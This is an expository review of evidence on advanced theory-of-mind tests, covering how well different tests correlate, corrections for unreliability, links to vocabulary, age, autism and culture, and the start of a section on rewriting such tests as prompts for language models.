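By studying the items, researchers can show that a task can be solved in a simpler way than by mindreading. This refutes the claim that the task requires mindreading, but it doesn't show that anyone solves it the simpler way. Different people may also solve it differently. An adult may see at once that the uncle didn't know about the apples, while a child may earn the same point by knowing what is polite.

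A test that meets the criteria may still not require reasoning about mental states, because raters can only rule out the simpler ways of passing it that they think of. The proportion of tests that meet the criteria also depends on which tests a review covers. Most of the classic tests that Quesque and Rossetti examined did not meet both criteria, whereas more than half of the tests in Tsui and colleagues' table do.

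To find out how people solve the items, researchers need data on the errors people make, or experiments that stop people from using one of the possible methods. One such experiment removed the words from the Eyes Test. Researchers could also show people the four words without the photograph. Anyone who reliably got more than about nine of the 36 items right, the score expected from guessing, would be getting help from the words alone.

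For the faux pas test, the researcher could write two versions of the pie story, one in which the uncle doesn't know that Kim has baked an apple pie and one in which he knows and wants to annoy her. The existing control stories don't offer this comparison, because nobody in them says anything wrong. A child who relies on manners will object to the uncle's remark in both versions but won't be able to say which was an accident. A child who can identify the accident has taken into account what the uncle knew, though she may have recognised a familiar kind of situation instead of reasoning it out.

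## Whether different tests agree with one another

If the popular tests all measure mindreading, children who are good at explaining a double bluff should usually also be good at spotting a faux pas. Researchers can check this without knowing how children solve either kind of item, by giving several tests to the same people and calculating how closely the scores correlate. The results conflict, and psychologists still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single entity (Dowker and Frye, 2025, *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*).

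### Studies that found little agreement

In 2017 Hayward and Homer reported on six widely used advanced tests in a sample of 107 children aged 7 to 13. They found problems with the reliability and validity of several tests, and no clear sign that the six had anything in common. According to Montgomery and colleagues, second-order false-belief stories and the Strange Stories correlated at 0.06 in this sample, which is surprisingly low given that both tests include questions about what characters think.

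Some of the children had trouble understanding the Strange Stories, so Hayward and Homer analysed only the items on which children passed the comprehension questions. This is fairer to the children but shortens the test, and shorter tests are usually less reliable. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.25, so the true correlation could be modest rather than zero.

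After Hayward and Homer adjusted for comprehension, scores improved with age on only one of the tests. Much of the apparent growth in mindreading could therefore be growth in understanding stories. But the adjustment may also remove some real differences in mindreading, because a child who can't see why a character is upset may fail a comprehension question for that reason.

In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults tasks chosen to differ in format, complexity and emotional content. Among four- and six-year-olds, a combined score on false-belief tasks was not significantly related to understanding hidden emotions, or to scores on the Eyes Test and the faux pas test. The adults' tests included the 36 photographs of the Eyes Test, 45 questions about beliefs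 about beliefs, and a test of understanding what speakers mean. Correlations between the adults' scores ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, so any two tests shared less than 2% of their variance.

Montgomery and colleagues object that Warnell and Redcay chose tasks for variety, without a theory of which ones should correlate. The objection is reasonable but limits the finding only a little. Researchers often use one of these tests and then write about "theory of mind" in general, and a varied set of tests is the right check on that practice. It is a weaker check on whether a narrower group of tests measures the same thing.

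Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) document multiple other cases in which theory-of-mind tasks do not agree. But we can't tell from a list of failures how often tests do agree, and some researchers have found much closer agreement.

### Stories and films that share one factor

In *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood*, 460 children aged 7 to 13 took the Strange Stories and the Silent Film task twice, one month apart. Scores on the two tests correlated strongly, even when the researchers controlled for verbal ability and narrative comprehension. A single factor accounted for what the items had in common. Children's scores on this factor correlated at more than 0.80 between the two sessions, so it reflects something stable. The researchers also found no differential item functioning across gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status, meaning equally able children from different groups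 had similar chances of answering each item well.

Devine and colleagues found a single factor again in the two large samples they used to develop automatic scoring. When they gave each test its own factor in the first sample, the two factors correlated at 0.87. A correlation between factors excludes most measurement error, so this figure is not directly comparable with Hayward and Homer's 0.06. The 11 questions together had a reliability of only 0.57. A test half as long would have a reliability of about 0.40, so the children's ordinary scores on the two tests should correlate at only about 0.35.

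The Silent Film task closely resembles the Strange Stories, however, with the same kind of question and similar scoring. The results are good evidence that replacing text with film makes little difference to which children do well, but they can't show whether the Eyes Test or the faux pas test measures the same ability. The shared factor could not be just a habit of mentioning thoughts and feelings, because counts of such mentions did not fit a one-factor model well.

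In *Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood*, Devine, White and colleagues (2016) found a single factor behind ten-year-olds' performance on tests using stories, silent films and triangles. Among the 137 children, scores on the triangles and the Strange Stories correlated at 0.34. The triangles have no faces or speech, so the agreement between tests extends to quite different material.

When the same researchers tested these children earlier, at age six, two stories about a character's mistaken belief, with the same kind of question, correlated at 0.41. Two first-order false-belief tasks, one with a moved object and one with a misleading box, correlated at 0.27. If single items this similar correlate no more strongly than this, we should expect weak correlations between short tests that use different materials.

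### One scale from desires to second-order beliefs

Another way to look for a single ability is to check whether tasks form one scale from easy to hard. Rasch scaling, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is a more forgiving version of the Guttman scale that deals in probabilities. It places children and tasks on the same scale and assumes that a child's chance of passing depends only on the gap between her ability and the task's difficulty:

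chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a child's ability equals a task's difficulty, she has a 50% chance of passing it. If the model fits, one number per child is enough to describe how she does on every task. The model should fit badly if some children are good at one kind of task and others at another, regardless of difficulty.

Christopher Osterhaus and colleagues in Munich used this method in a 2022 study. They followed 155 children from age four to six and combined tasks from the preschool scale with harder ones. In one of the new tasks, a child throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains a classmate's cupcake. In another, one puppet "knows" where a sticker is and another only "guesses", and the child being tested has to decide which to trust. The researchers also used second-order false-belief stories and a few of the Strange Stories.

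At age five, the second-order story had a difficulty of 1.52, compared with −1.43 for a standard false-belief task. The model therefore predicts that a child with an ability of zero has an 18% chance of passing the story and an 81% chance of passing the false-belief task. The actual pass rates among the five-year-olds were 20% for the story and 77% for the false-belief task.

The model fitted at all three ages by the usual criteria, and only one item, a Strange Story about a metaphor, clearly did not fit. Children's scores were also moderately stable, with correlations of 0.54 from age four to five, 0.48 from five to six, and 0.40 from four to six. Osterhaus and colleagues conclude that early and advanced theory of mind are conceptually continuous. Their conclusion is stronger because the children were almost exactly the same age at each round of testing, so the tasks can't have correlated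 simply because older children do better at everything.

The evidence is weaker for advanced theory of mind than for the preschool skills. The second-order story and two Strange Stories were the only advanced tasks among the ten at age six. One of the Strange Stories was the metaphor story, which fit poorly, and 94% of the children passed the other. Estimated reliability was also low, at most 0.52 at age four, 0.48 at five and 0.32 at six. With scores this noisy and about 120 to 130 children in each round, a second dimension would be easy to miss.

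The scale also worked differently at different ages. When the researchers compared children's results at age four with their later results, all six repeated tasks showed large differential item functioning, meaning that a four-year-old and a six-year-old with the same estimated ability could have quite different chances of passing the same task. This makes it risky to use the scale to measure how much a child has improved.

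### Three factors in primary school

In 2016 Osterhaus, Susanne Koerber and Beate Sodian published three studies of 82, 466 and 402 children aged about eight to ten. They used a wider range of advanced tests and found that these formed three factors rather than a single Rasch scale. *Age-Related Changes in Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood* (Wang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three-part framework and describes which tests belong to each part.

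| Factor | What the child has to do | Tests | Improvement from 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | Work out what people think, feel or mean | Belief stories, Strange Stories, Eyes Test | Yes |
| Reasoning about ambiguity | Understand how incomplete information looks to someone else | Partly covered drawings | Yes |
| Recognising transgressions | Notice that someone has broken a social rule | Faux pas test | No |

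In the drawing task, a child sees a picture of a ship arriving too late to save a drowning witch. The experimenter then covers everything except the tip of the ship and the point of the witch's hat, so that only two triangles show. A cartoon character called Tim, who has never seen the full picture, arrives, and the child has to say what Tim thinks it is. "A ship and a witch" is wrong, because Tim has no way of knowing that. Unlike Sally, Tim doesn't have to hold one particular wrong belief, so the child has to understand that the two triangles could be almost anything to him.

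Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, criticises how the 2016 team tested its three factors. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for a pattern and confirmatory factor analysis to test one they have specified in advance. Navarro argues that a pattern found by the first analysis will fit almost automatically when tested on the same data. Testing the pattern on new children gives much stronger evidence.

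Osterhaus and Koerber provided some of this evidence in 2021, with children aged five to eight. They again modelled three advanced factors, and each correlated significantly with first-order theory of mind. So the factors can be distinct and still share some basis in earlier development. Wang and colleagues cite this study and another longitudinal one as evidence that children stop improving at recognising transgressions at around age seven. That conflicts with earlier findings that children improve on the faux pas test until about 11, perhaps because researchers use different versions of the test.

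Different growth patterns suggest different abilities, but a test also stops showing growth if its remaining items are too easy or badly written. It is unclear whether recognising transgressions is a mindreading ability, since knowledge of good manners could produce a separate factor.

Wang and colleagues tested 83 Australian and 126 Chinese children aged five to eleven. The Chinese children scored lower on the Eyes Test and the Strange Stories but not on the faux pas test or the drawings. This fits the framework, which assigns only those two of the four tests to social reasoning. But it is weak evidence for a single ability behind both tests, because many differences between the groups could affect scores on both. For example, 77% of the Australian mothers had a university degree, compared with 52% of the Chinese mothers.

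### How much noise can explain

Random error weakens correlations by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the abilities behind two tests correlate at 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Because of random error, researchers should expect the test scores to correlate at about 0.33 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6)), just over half the correlation between the abilities.

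The formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The table does this for four of the tests that Montgomery and colleagues gave to 207 students, using the reliabilities from that sample: 0.69 for the Imposing Memory Test, 0.64 for the triangles, 0.48 for the Strange Stories and 0.31 for the short Eyes Test.

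| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and Imposing Memory Test | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Triangles and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Triangles and Imposing Memory Test | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Eyes Test and Imposing Memory Test | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Eyes Test and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eyes Test and triangles | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The corrected correlations are all higher, some more than double the original values, but none is close to 1. If the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory Test measured exactly the same ability, they should have correlated at about 0.58 in this sample. They correlated at 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval that extends only to about 0.40. Noise therefore explains only part of the weak agreement among these adults.

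Noise is an even less likely explanation for the low correlations among Warnell and Redcay's adults. For a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as 0.125, two tests would need reliabilities of about 0.2. The Eyes Test is not very reliable, but in most studies its reliability is well above 0.2. The calculation is less clear-cut for Hayward and Homer's children. If the correlation between the two story tests was 0.25, the top of its confidence interval, reliabilities of about 0.4 would be low enough to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to that level.

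These corrections are rough. In the Munich study, the correlation of 0.54 between scores at ages four and five becomes about 1.08 when corrected with the highest reliability estimates, and a true correlation can't be above 1. Either the reliability estimates were too low or the observed correlation was high by chance. Correction also doesn't remove the effect of auxiliary demands that two tests share. If the Strange Stories and the Silent Film task both favour children who write well, their scores will agree partly because of writing skill, and correcting for random error will make that misleading agreement look stronger.

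### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Osterhaus and colleagues offer another explanation for weak correlations. They argue that children develop these skills in sequence, so tasks of very different difficulty will correlate weakly in a narrow age group even if they measure the same ability.

This effect can be strong. Among their four-year-olds, 86% passed the task about different desires and 4% passed the second-order story. Even if every child who passed the story also passed the desires task, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.08. Nearly all the children who pass the desires task fail the story, so passing the first barely helps predict whether a child will pass the second.

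This is a good reason not to read much into a low correlation between an easy task and a hard one. But the effect shrinks quickly as the tasks get closer in difficulty. With pass rates of 60% and 40%, the correlation would be 0.67 if everyone who passed the harder task also passed the easier one. The problem is usually smaller for total scores on longer tests than for single pass-or-fail tasks, as long as the scores are well spread out.

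Warnell and Redcay report wide variation in performance on all their tasks, and Montgomery and colleagues also found wide variation and no ceiling effects. Differences in difficulty may have weakened the correlations somewhat in both studies, but they probably can't account for correlations close to zero. A narrow age range doesn't explain Hayward and Homer's result either, because their children were between 7 and 13, and such a wide range would normally raise the correlation between any two tests on which children improve with age.

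The Munich researchers' argument is more convincing about how children develop than about how children of the same age differ. Children can master tasks in a fixed order even if the tasks draw on different abilities. They crawl before they ride bicycles, for example, but early crawlers don't necessarily become the best cyclists. A good fit to the Rasch model among children of the same age is stronger evidence of a shared ability, because it also requires children who do well on some tasks to do well on others. But that evidence comes from children aged six and under, on tasks that are mostly about simple beliefs.

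### One ability or several

The remaining explanation is that the tests measure several abilities. To examine this, Navarro compared mindreading tests with tests of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary) and fluid intelligence (solving new problems). Several kinds of analysis led to much the same conclusion, that the mindreading tests measure more than general cognitive ability but don't measure a single mindreading ability.

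Navarro also cites brain-imaging research in which different mindreading tasks produced distinct patterns of activity, with some overlap. This fits the idea that mindreading involves several abilities. However, watching animated triangles and reading a story would probably produce different patterns even if people used the same ability to understand both, because one task involves movement and the other involves words.

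Montgomery and colleagues think that at least some of the tests share an underlying factor in adults. They call the factor behind the Strange Stories, the Imposing Memory Test and the triangles "protagonist perspective", because all three require participants to make sense of characters' actions. The correlation between the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory Test fell only from 0.27 to 0.26 when the researchers controlled for vocabulary, executive function, age and social background. The answer format is also unlikely to explain the correlation, since participants explain the Strange Stories in their own words but answer true or false on the Imposing Memory Test.

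The evidence for the other factor in that analysis is weak. The Eyes Test and a four-item questionnaire about people's own mindreading loaded on it with opposite signs, but the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The researchers kept the factor because its eigenvalue, a measure of how much variance a factor accounts for, was 1.03, just above the conventional minimum of 1. Five unrelated tests would often produce a second factor that large in a sample of this size. Montgomery and colleagues call the factor uninterpretable. The "protagonist perspective" factor is better supported, but it also came from an exploratory analysis and needs testing with new participants.

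Different studies also find different factors. In the 2016 study of primary-school children, the Eyes Test grouped with the Strange Stories and the belief stories, but among the students it did not. In 2020 Meinhardt-Injac and colleagues found two components in people aged 11 to 25: recognising mental states from cues such as the eyes, and reasoning about them in words. The students' scores on the triangles grouped with their scores on the stories, although that division might suggest they would group with the Eyes Test, since both tests are visual.

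Abilities may become more or less separate as children grow up, which could explain some of these differences. The triangles and the Strange Stories correlated at 0.34 in ten-year-olds and 0.18 in students. But this gap could be due to chance, and the studies used different versions of the tests, so these results don't show whether mindreading becomes more divided with age. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tests to large groups of different ages, or follow one group into adulthood.

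The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. Devine and Hughes used two tests with much the same questions and found one factor. Osterhaus, Koerber and Sodian added drawings and faux pas stories and found three. Both results can be right, because a second factor might well have appeared if the ten-year-olds who took the Silent Film task had also looked at covered drawings.

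A factor can reflect a shared auxiliary demand as easily as a shared ability. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure each proposed ability in at least two formats. For example, they could test reasoning about ambiguity with half-heard conversations as well as covered drawings. If the two ambiguity tests agreed with each other more than the covered-drawings test agreed with picture tests of other abilities, that would be good evidence of a distinct ability.

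Weak correlations between tests don't rule out a common set of concepts either. Montgomery and colleagues point out that concepts of mind are closely connected. For example, Sally looks in the basket because she wants her marble and believes it is there, and she will be surprised not to find it. Everyone may use these same concepts on every test, but if nearly all older children and adults have them, differences in scores must come from something else. Similarly, most adults can add, but tests of adding up a shopping bill and keeping score at cricket might correlate weakly because people differ mainly in how much they know about cricket.

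The evidence therefore fits poorly with the idea that all the popular tests measure one general mindreading ability that varies between people. It fits better with the idea that they measure a moderately coherent skill at explaining what characters do and say, plus other, loosely related skills. It's less clear how many of those other skills are kinds of mindreading.

Montgomery and colleagues recommend giving participants several tests and analysing each one separately, because a combined score can hide differences in what the tests measure. Combining scores makes sense for the Strange Stories and the Silent Film task, because children's scores on the two tests reflect a common factor, and Devine and colleagues report that the combined score is more reliable than either test alone. There is no similar case for adding the Eyes Test. If it were added, a child with a good vocabulary and a poor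 understanding of double bluffs could get the same total as a child with the opposite profile.

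## How scores relate to language, age, diagnosis and social life

If a test measures mindreading, children should score higher as they get older, and those who score high should tend to get on well with their classmates. Scores should not depend mainly on vocabulary. But older children also know more words, and children who know more words may make friends more easily, so a single correlation can have several explanations.

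### Language and inhibition

Osterhaus and Bosacki's meta-analyses found that scores on advanced tests rise with language skills and, more weakly, with inhibition. The link with language could reflect a demand of the tests other than mindreading, such as putting an explanation into words. But children also learn about minds through conversation, by hearing people talk about what they hoped, forgot or misunderstood. If language helps children get better at mindreading, scores on a good mindreading test should correlate with language skills.

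Inhibition raises the same problem. To say where Sally will look, a child has to hold back their own knowledge of where the marble is. This could count as an auxiliary demand, or as part of mindreading itself, since Quesque and Rossetti's nonmerging criterion requires keeping one's own view apart from another person's. Sitting patiently through a dozen stories also takes self-control, but of a kind unrelated to understanding minds.

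Researchers often control for language statistically, but this doesn't cleanly separate mindreading from language skill. It removes everything that mindreading and language scores share, including any real mindreading that children gained through language. It can also leave some of the effect of language in place, because a short vocabulary test doesn't measure how well a child follows a long story.

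Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, a critique of the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind, cite research in which vocabulary accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in Strange Stories scores. The figure was much lower among the Chinese and Australian children whom Wang and colleagues tested. Vocabulary correlated with the Strange Stories at about 0.65 in both countries, which corresponds to roughly 40% of the variation. Part of that is due to age, since the children were between five and eleven. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would correlate among children of the same age:

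partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the test and vocabulary, r₁₃ is the correlation between the test and age, and r₂₃ is the correlation between vocabulary and age. Applying the formula to the published correlations gives the "same age" columns below.

| Correlation with vocabulary | China, all ages | China, same age | Australia, all ages | Australia, same age |
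|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Faux pas test | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Eyes Test | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Covered drawings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Among children of the same age, vocabulary accounts for about 10–13% of the variation in Strange Stories scores. This is a meaningful share, but differences in mindreading could still account for much of the rest.

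Statistical control can mislead when two variables are closely correlated, as age and vocabulary were in Wang and colleagues' study (0.79 in both countries). Differences in Eyes Test scores between age groups disappeared when they controlled for vocabulary, and they concluded that scores depend largely on knowing words for mental states. But the analysis had little chance of separating the effects of age and vocabulary, and vocabulary was only weakly related to scores among children of the same age.

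### Growing up, with and without better vocabulary

Meinhardt-Injac, Daum and Meinhardt (2020), in *Theory of mind development from adolescence to adulthood*, looked for improvement in mindreading beyond general mental growth. They tested 267 people aged 11 to 25 in Mainz, Germany. Participants took the 36-photograph Eyes Test, with definitions of the words to hand, and a version of the faux pas test in which they marked any hurtful remark in a written episode. The researchers also measured three other abilities:

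- **Vocabulary:** finding the one real word among four invented ones.
- **Reasoning:** completing patterns of shapes.
- **Inhibition:** judging whether a face was male or female while ignoring a house superimposed on it.

Scores on both mindreading tests rose with age. With the three abilities held constant, Eyes Test scores still rose by about one standard deviation between ages 11 and 25, but faux pas scores no longer rose significantly with age. This difference between the tests was itself significant, which many studies of this kind fail to check.

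Meinhardt-Injac and colleagues conclude that reading minds from faces keeps developing through adolescence, while reasoning about minds in words improves along with general mental ability. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If adolescents use their growing vocabulary and reasoning to understand why a remark hurts, they are getting better at understanding people, even though statistically controlling for those abilities removes the improvement. The Eyes Test also correlated more strongly with vocabulary (0.52) than the faux pas test did (0.35), so it was not the less verbal test here. The researchers suggest that growth in emotion recognition might explain the Eyes Test result.

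The study compared different people at each age. In *A longitudinal study of theory of mind across the lifespan*, Erceg, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) instead tested the same people three times, about two years apart. One of their tests was the Sandbox task, a version of the Sally story with a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. The experimenter buries an object in a long box filled with polystyrene, a character leaves, and someone moves the object. The participant then points to where the character will look. The further the participant points towards the object's real position, the more her own knowledge has influenced her. From this distance, the researchers subtract her error on a memory question, which asks where the object was first buried.

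The 187 participants who completed the Sandbox task three times were aged 3 to 80. Children aged 6 to 9 showed more bias than adults under 65, and no other age groups differed significantly. Even this difference is doubtful, because the paper reports its p-value as both 0.0021 and 0.0061, on either side of the 0.004 significance threshold, and the overall effect of age disappeared when the researchers excluded the most extreme scores. Erceg and colleagues conclude that mindreading stays relatively stable after childhood.

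A flat curve can mean that people have finished developing or that the test is too crude to detect further change. The youngest group's results point to the second explanation. Children aged three to five did not differ significantly from adults, although many children that age still fail the ordinary false-belief task. Erceg and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates age differences, and it may. But the study had only 31 preschoolers, whose scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a large difference. If it can't distinguish preschoolers from adults, its failure to distinguish teenagers from adults is very weak evidence that development has finished by adolescence.

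The study's Eyes Test results have a similar weakness. The 121 participants, aged 6 to 80, took short versions of the test, nearly always with 12 photographs, and those under 18 had easier words. On 12 items, someone with a 75% chance of getting each one right will typically score about 12 percentage points above or below 75% by luck. In the first round, participants aged 10 to 17 averaged 66% and adults under 65 averaged 75%. The difference was moderate and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger Mainz study, which used three times as many photographs, found that scores clearly rose over much the same ages. So, at least for adolescents, the flat age curve is weak evidence that the ability has matured.

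The evidence is even weaker for old age, since only 15 people over 65 completed the Eyes Test three times. Of the 588 people who took the test at least once, only about one in five completed three rounds, and those who kept coming back may be unusually healthy or sociable.

### Classmates and teachers

*Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic* (Devine, Byrne and Kovatchev, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that scores on advanced tests matter outside the test. The researchers gave the Silent Film task, five Strange Stories and three triangle animations to 1,020 British children aged 8 to 13. Classmates named the children they most and least liked to spend time with, and cast each other in an imaginary play, in roles such as "someone who plays fair". Teachers rated social skills such as leadership and understanding what others need. The researchers combined the classmates'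 answers and teachers' ratings into one measure of social adjustment.

Mindreading correlated with social adjustment at 0.57. The standardised effect was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.50) after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, executive function, emotion recognition, symptoms of mental health and neurodevelopmental conditions, age, gender, eligibility for free school meals and ethnic minority status. If two children are alike in all these respects but one is a standard deviation better at mindreading, we should expect her to be about a third of a standard deviation better adjusted. The result changed little when the researchers left out teachers' ratings of social skills, so it doesn't depend on teachers thinking well of articulate children.

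This is good criterion evidence for the three tests together. It doesn't show how useful a single child's score would be, because the analysis used factors rather than ordinary scores, which would predict less. It also doesn't extend to the Eyes Test or the faux pas test.

The children took the tests and rated each other at about the same time, so popular children may get more practice at understanding others. Devine and colleagues think mindreading comes first, and cite an earlier study of theirs in which it predicted later social adjustment but not the reverse. However, Banerjee, Watling and Caputi reported in 2011 that children's understanding of faux pas and their peer relations each predicted the other over time. Either pattern would be compatible with a valid test, but the direction matters more to a school considering teaching mindreading to help pupils make friends.

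Gernsbacher and Yergeau list many studies in which mindreading scores did not significantly predict social skills, peer relations or empathy. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it can seem, because a study of 100 people will miss a true correlation of 0.19 about half the time. Clemmensen, Bartels-Velthuis and colleagues (2016), in *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Danish Version*, found no significant link between 74 Danish children's scores on a storybook test of mindreading and their parents' ratings of social responsiveness. They analysed autistic and typically developing children separately, so only a correlation above about 0.3 would have been significant.

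Some of the listed studies are harder to dismiss, including one that found no significant link between test scores and everyday social skills in 398 children. A sample that large would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.19. The findings most likely conflict because the link depends on which tests and outcomes researchers use. Evidence that the Strange Stories and Silent Film task predict popularity therefore doesn't show that another test does.

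### The dispute about autism

As with the Eyes Test, lower scores among autistic people are evidence that a test is valid only if autistic people have trouble understanding minds. Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject this assumption, pointing out that many autistic people pass the tests and that many other children fail them, including deaf children and children with language impairments or epilepsy. Autism by definition involves difficulties with communication, so low scores on a verbal test need not reflect trouble understanding minds.

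Gernsbacher and Yergeau also argue that the founding results don't replicate. In a 1986 experiment, autistic children had much more trouble putting pictures in order when the story depended on what a character knew or intended. Four other research teams repeated the experiment and didn't find the difference. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that the group difference on the Strange Stories also shrank, based on more than a dozen replications. The table gives the gap between autistic and non-autistic groups in standard deviations. A negative number means the autistic group scored lower.

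| Test | Original gap | Gap in replications | 99.9% confidence interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture stories about intentions | −1.71 | −0.04 | −0.69 to 0.61 | −0.43 to 0.35 |
| Strange Stories | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.02 | −0.38 to −0.08 |

The original studies clearly overestimated the gaps by a wide margin. But Gernsbacher and Yergeau use 99.9% intervals, which are much wider than the usual 95%. Their interval for the Strange Stories includes zero, but the 95% interval does not. The replications are therefore better evidence of a small average difference than of none. With a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, about 41% of autistic people would score above the non-autistic average, so we can infer almost nothing about any one person from the difference.

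The critics' other main argument is that the tests correlate weakly with each other. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test was only 0.09. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post written in reply, argues that this is unsurprising because finding the reason for a remark and reading an emotion from someone's eyes are different skills. Each test could still capture a different part of autistic people's difficulties. Even two false-belief tasks can make different demands, since the Sally story requires a child to follow events while a task with a misleading box involves a more complicated question.

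The reply is right that weak correlations don't rule out group differences. Older people have worse hearing and stiffer knees than younger people, on average, even if the two problems hardly correlate among people of the same age. But that doesn't make hearing and knee flexibility parts of a single ability. To show that the tests measure parts of a single difficulty with understanding minds, researchers need evidence that something connects the parts, and that it isn't language. Clemmensen and colleagues found a little evidence of a connection. Among their 33 autistic children, scores on the storybook test correlated with scores on both the Strange Stories and the triangles.

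Control stories help separate difficulty with mindreading from difficulty with language. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* compared 33 autistic and 33 typically developing children on stories about mental states and about nature. The autistic children scored lower on both kinds, and the gap was not significantly larger for the stories about mental states. Children's verbal ability was strongly related to their scores. This looks more like a general difficulty with stories than a specific difficulty with minds, although a sample of 66 could miss a modest extra difficulty with minds. In research with adults, *Judging meaning* found that the triangles test shared a factor with tests of grammar and narrative inference. The researchers therefore doubt that the autistic participants had an isolated difficulty with theory of mind.

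Devine and colleagues studied traits instead of diagnoses. Children whose teachers reported more autistic traits had lower mindreading scores, but so did children with more symptoms of anxiety, aggression or inattention. When the researchers separated what these traits and symptoms have in common from what is specific to each, the common part predicted lower mindreading scores, with an effect of −0.15. The effect of specifically autistic traits was −0.12 and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two estimates are too close to show that only the common part matters, but they suggest that low scores are not unique to autism.

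Real conversations may be a fairer test. Gernsbacher and Yergeau describe a study in which autistic adults worked out what their conversation partner had been thinking and feeling as well as others did. They also cite evidence that non-autistic people often misread autistic people, which researchers call the double empathy problem. If both groups misread each other, a test based only on how non-autistic people think and behave will detect only the autistic group's difficulty.

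The claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind is therefore wrong, and a lower autistic average is poor evidence that a test is valid. The reply's more modest claim, that autistic people on average find some kinds of mindreading harder, is still plausible, but the tests can't establish it while scores depend so much on following and explaining stories.

### Taking a test to another country

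Cultural comparisons raise the problem of measurement invariance in a particularly clear form. A simple model of a test item is:

expected score = starting level + slope × ability

An item's slope is how much its score rises with ability, and its starting level is how easy it is for reasons other than ability. To compare two countries' averages, researchers need both to be the same in each country. If a story is about a game that is familiar in only one of the countries, its starting level will differ, and children of equal ability will get different scores.

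Adapting a test takes a lot of work even before anyone can check this. In *Assessing the construct validity of a theory of mind battery*, Salhi, Lancelot and colleagues (2023) adapted a French set of tests for Tunisian children. Two bilingual psychologists translated the material into Tunisian Arabic, and two other specialists merged the versions. After a trial with 45 children, the team redrew some pictures, changed some concepts and added two stories about persuasion. Finally, two new translators put the text back into French so that the team could compare it with the original.

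The researchers gave the tests to 179 children aged 7 to 12. With age controlled, a model with one factor for beliefs and another for emotions fitted the scores well. This supports using the tests within Tunisia, but it doesn't show that two factors fit better than one. It also doesn't show that a Tunisian child and a French child with the same score are equally good at mindreading, since any story could be easier in one country than in the other. The team planned a comparison with French data, which should begin with a test of measurement invariance.

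Salhi and colleagues also found that scores rose until about age ten and then levelled off. With about 30 children in each year group, a difference of less than half a standard deviation between two ages would not have been significant, so the children may well have kept improving.

Wang and colleagues found that Chinese children averaged 16.2 out of 28 on the Eyes Test, while Australian children averaged 18.9. This gap has several possible explanations besides a difference in mindreading. The photographs show white people's eyes, and adults tend to do better with faces from their own culture. Controlling for vocabulary helps little, because the two groups took different vocabulary tests.

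On the Strange Stories, the Chinese children averaged 14.1 out of 24 and the comparison group averaged 15.9. Full marks on a story required naming the right mental state, and the researchers suggest that Chinese children may be more used to explaining people by their behaviour. If the average Chinese child understood the stories equally well but lost a point on two of the 12 for not naming the mental state, that would account for the whole gap.

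Groups with similar total scores can also differ on particular questions. The two groups did equally well on the faux pas test overall, but the Chinese children were less accurate at identifying the hurtful remark. Some lost the point even though they understood what the speaker intended. They explained that the offended child should put up with the remark because the two were friends and no harm was meant.

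In the task with the covered drawings, a second character, Jane, also looks at the two triangles, and a child earns full credit only by attributing different ideas about them to Tim and Jane. The oldest Australian children more often attributed the same idea to both characters, while the Chinese children more often used their own knowledge of the picture in their answers. Only the second mistake is clearly a failure to set aside one's own knowledge. Researchers would need larger samples to find out which items work differently across the two groups, and they would need to match children on overall ability and compare their answers item by item.

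## Human tests given to language models

A children's test needs bigger changes for a language model than for children in another country, because a model can't watch puppets or point to a box. Researchers usually rewrite the test as a prompt, the text that a model receives and responds to.

### From puppets to prompts

A typical prompt contains an instruction, a story and one question. A child watching the Sally-Anne test acted out has to notice that Sally is away when Anne moves the marble, and remember it. The written version states that Sally is away, and that sentence is still in the prompt when the model answers the question.

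Animations lose more when they are put into words. Writing that the big triangle coaxes the small one gives away the answer, but listing only positions and speeds leaves out what makes the movement look like coaxing. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned the triangles and other visual tests into written descriptions for *CogToM*, and acknowledge that these are less true to life than the originals.

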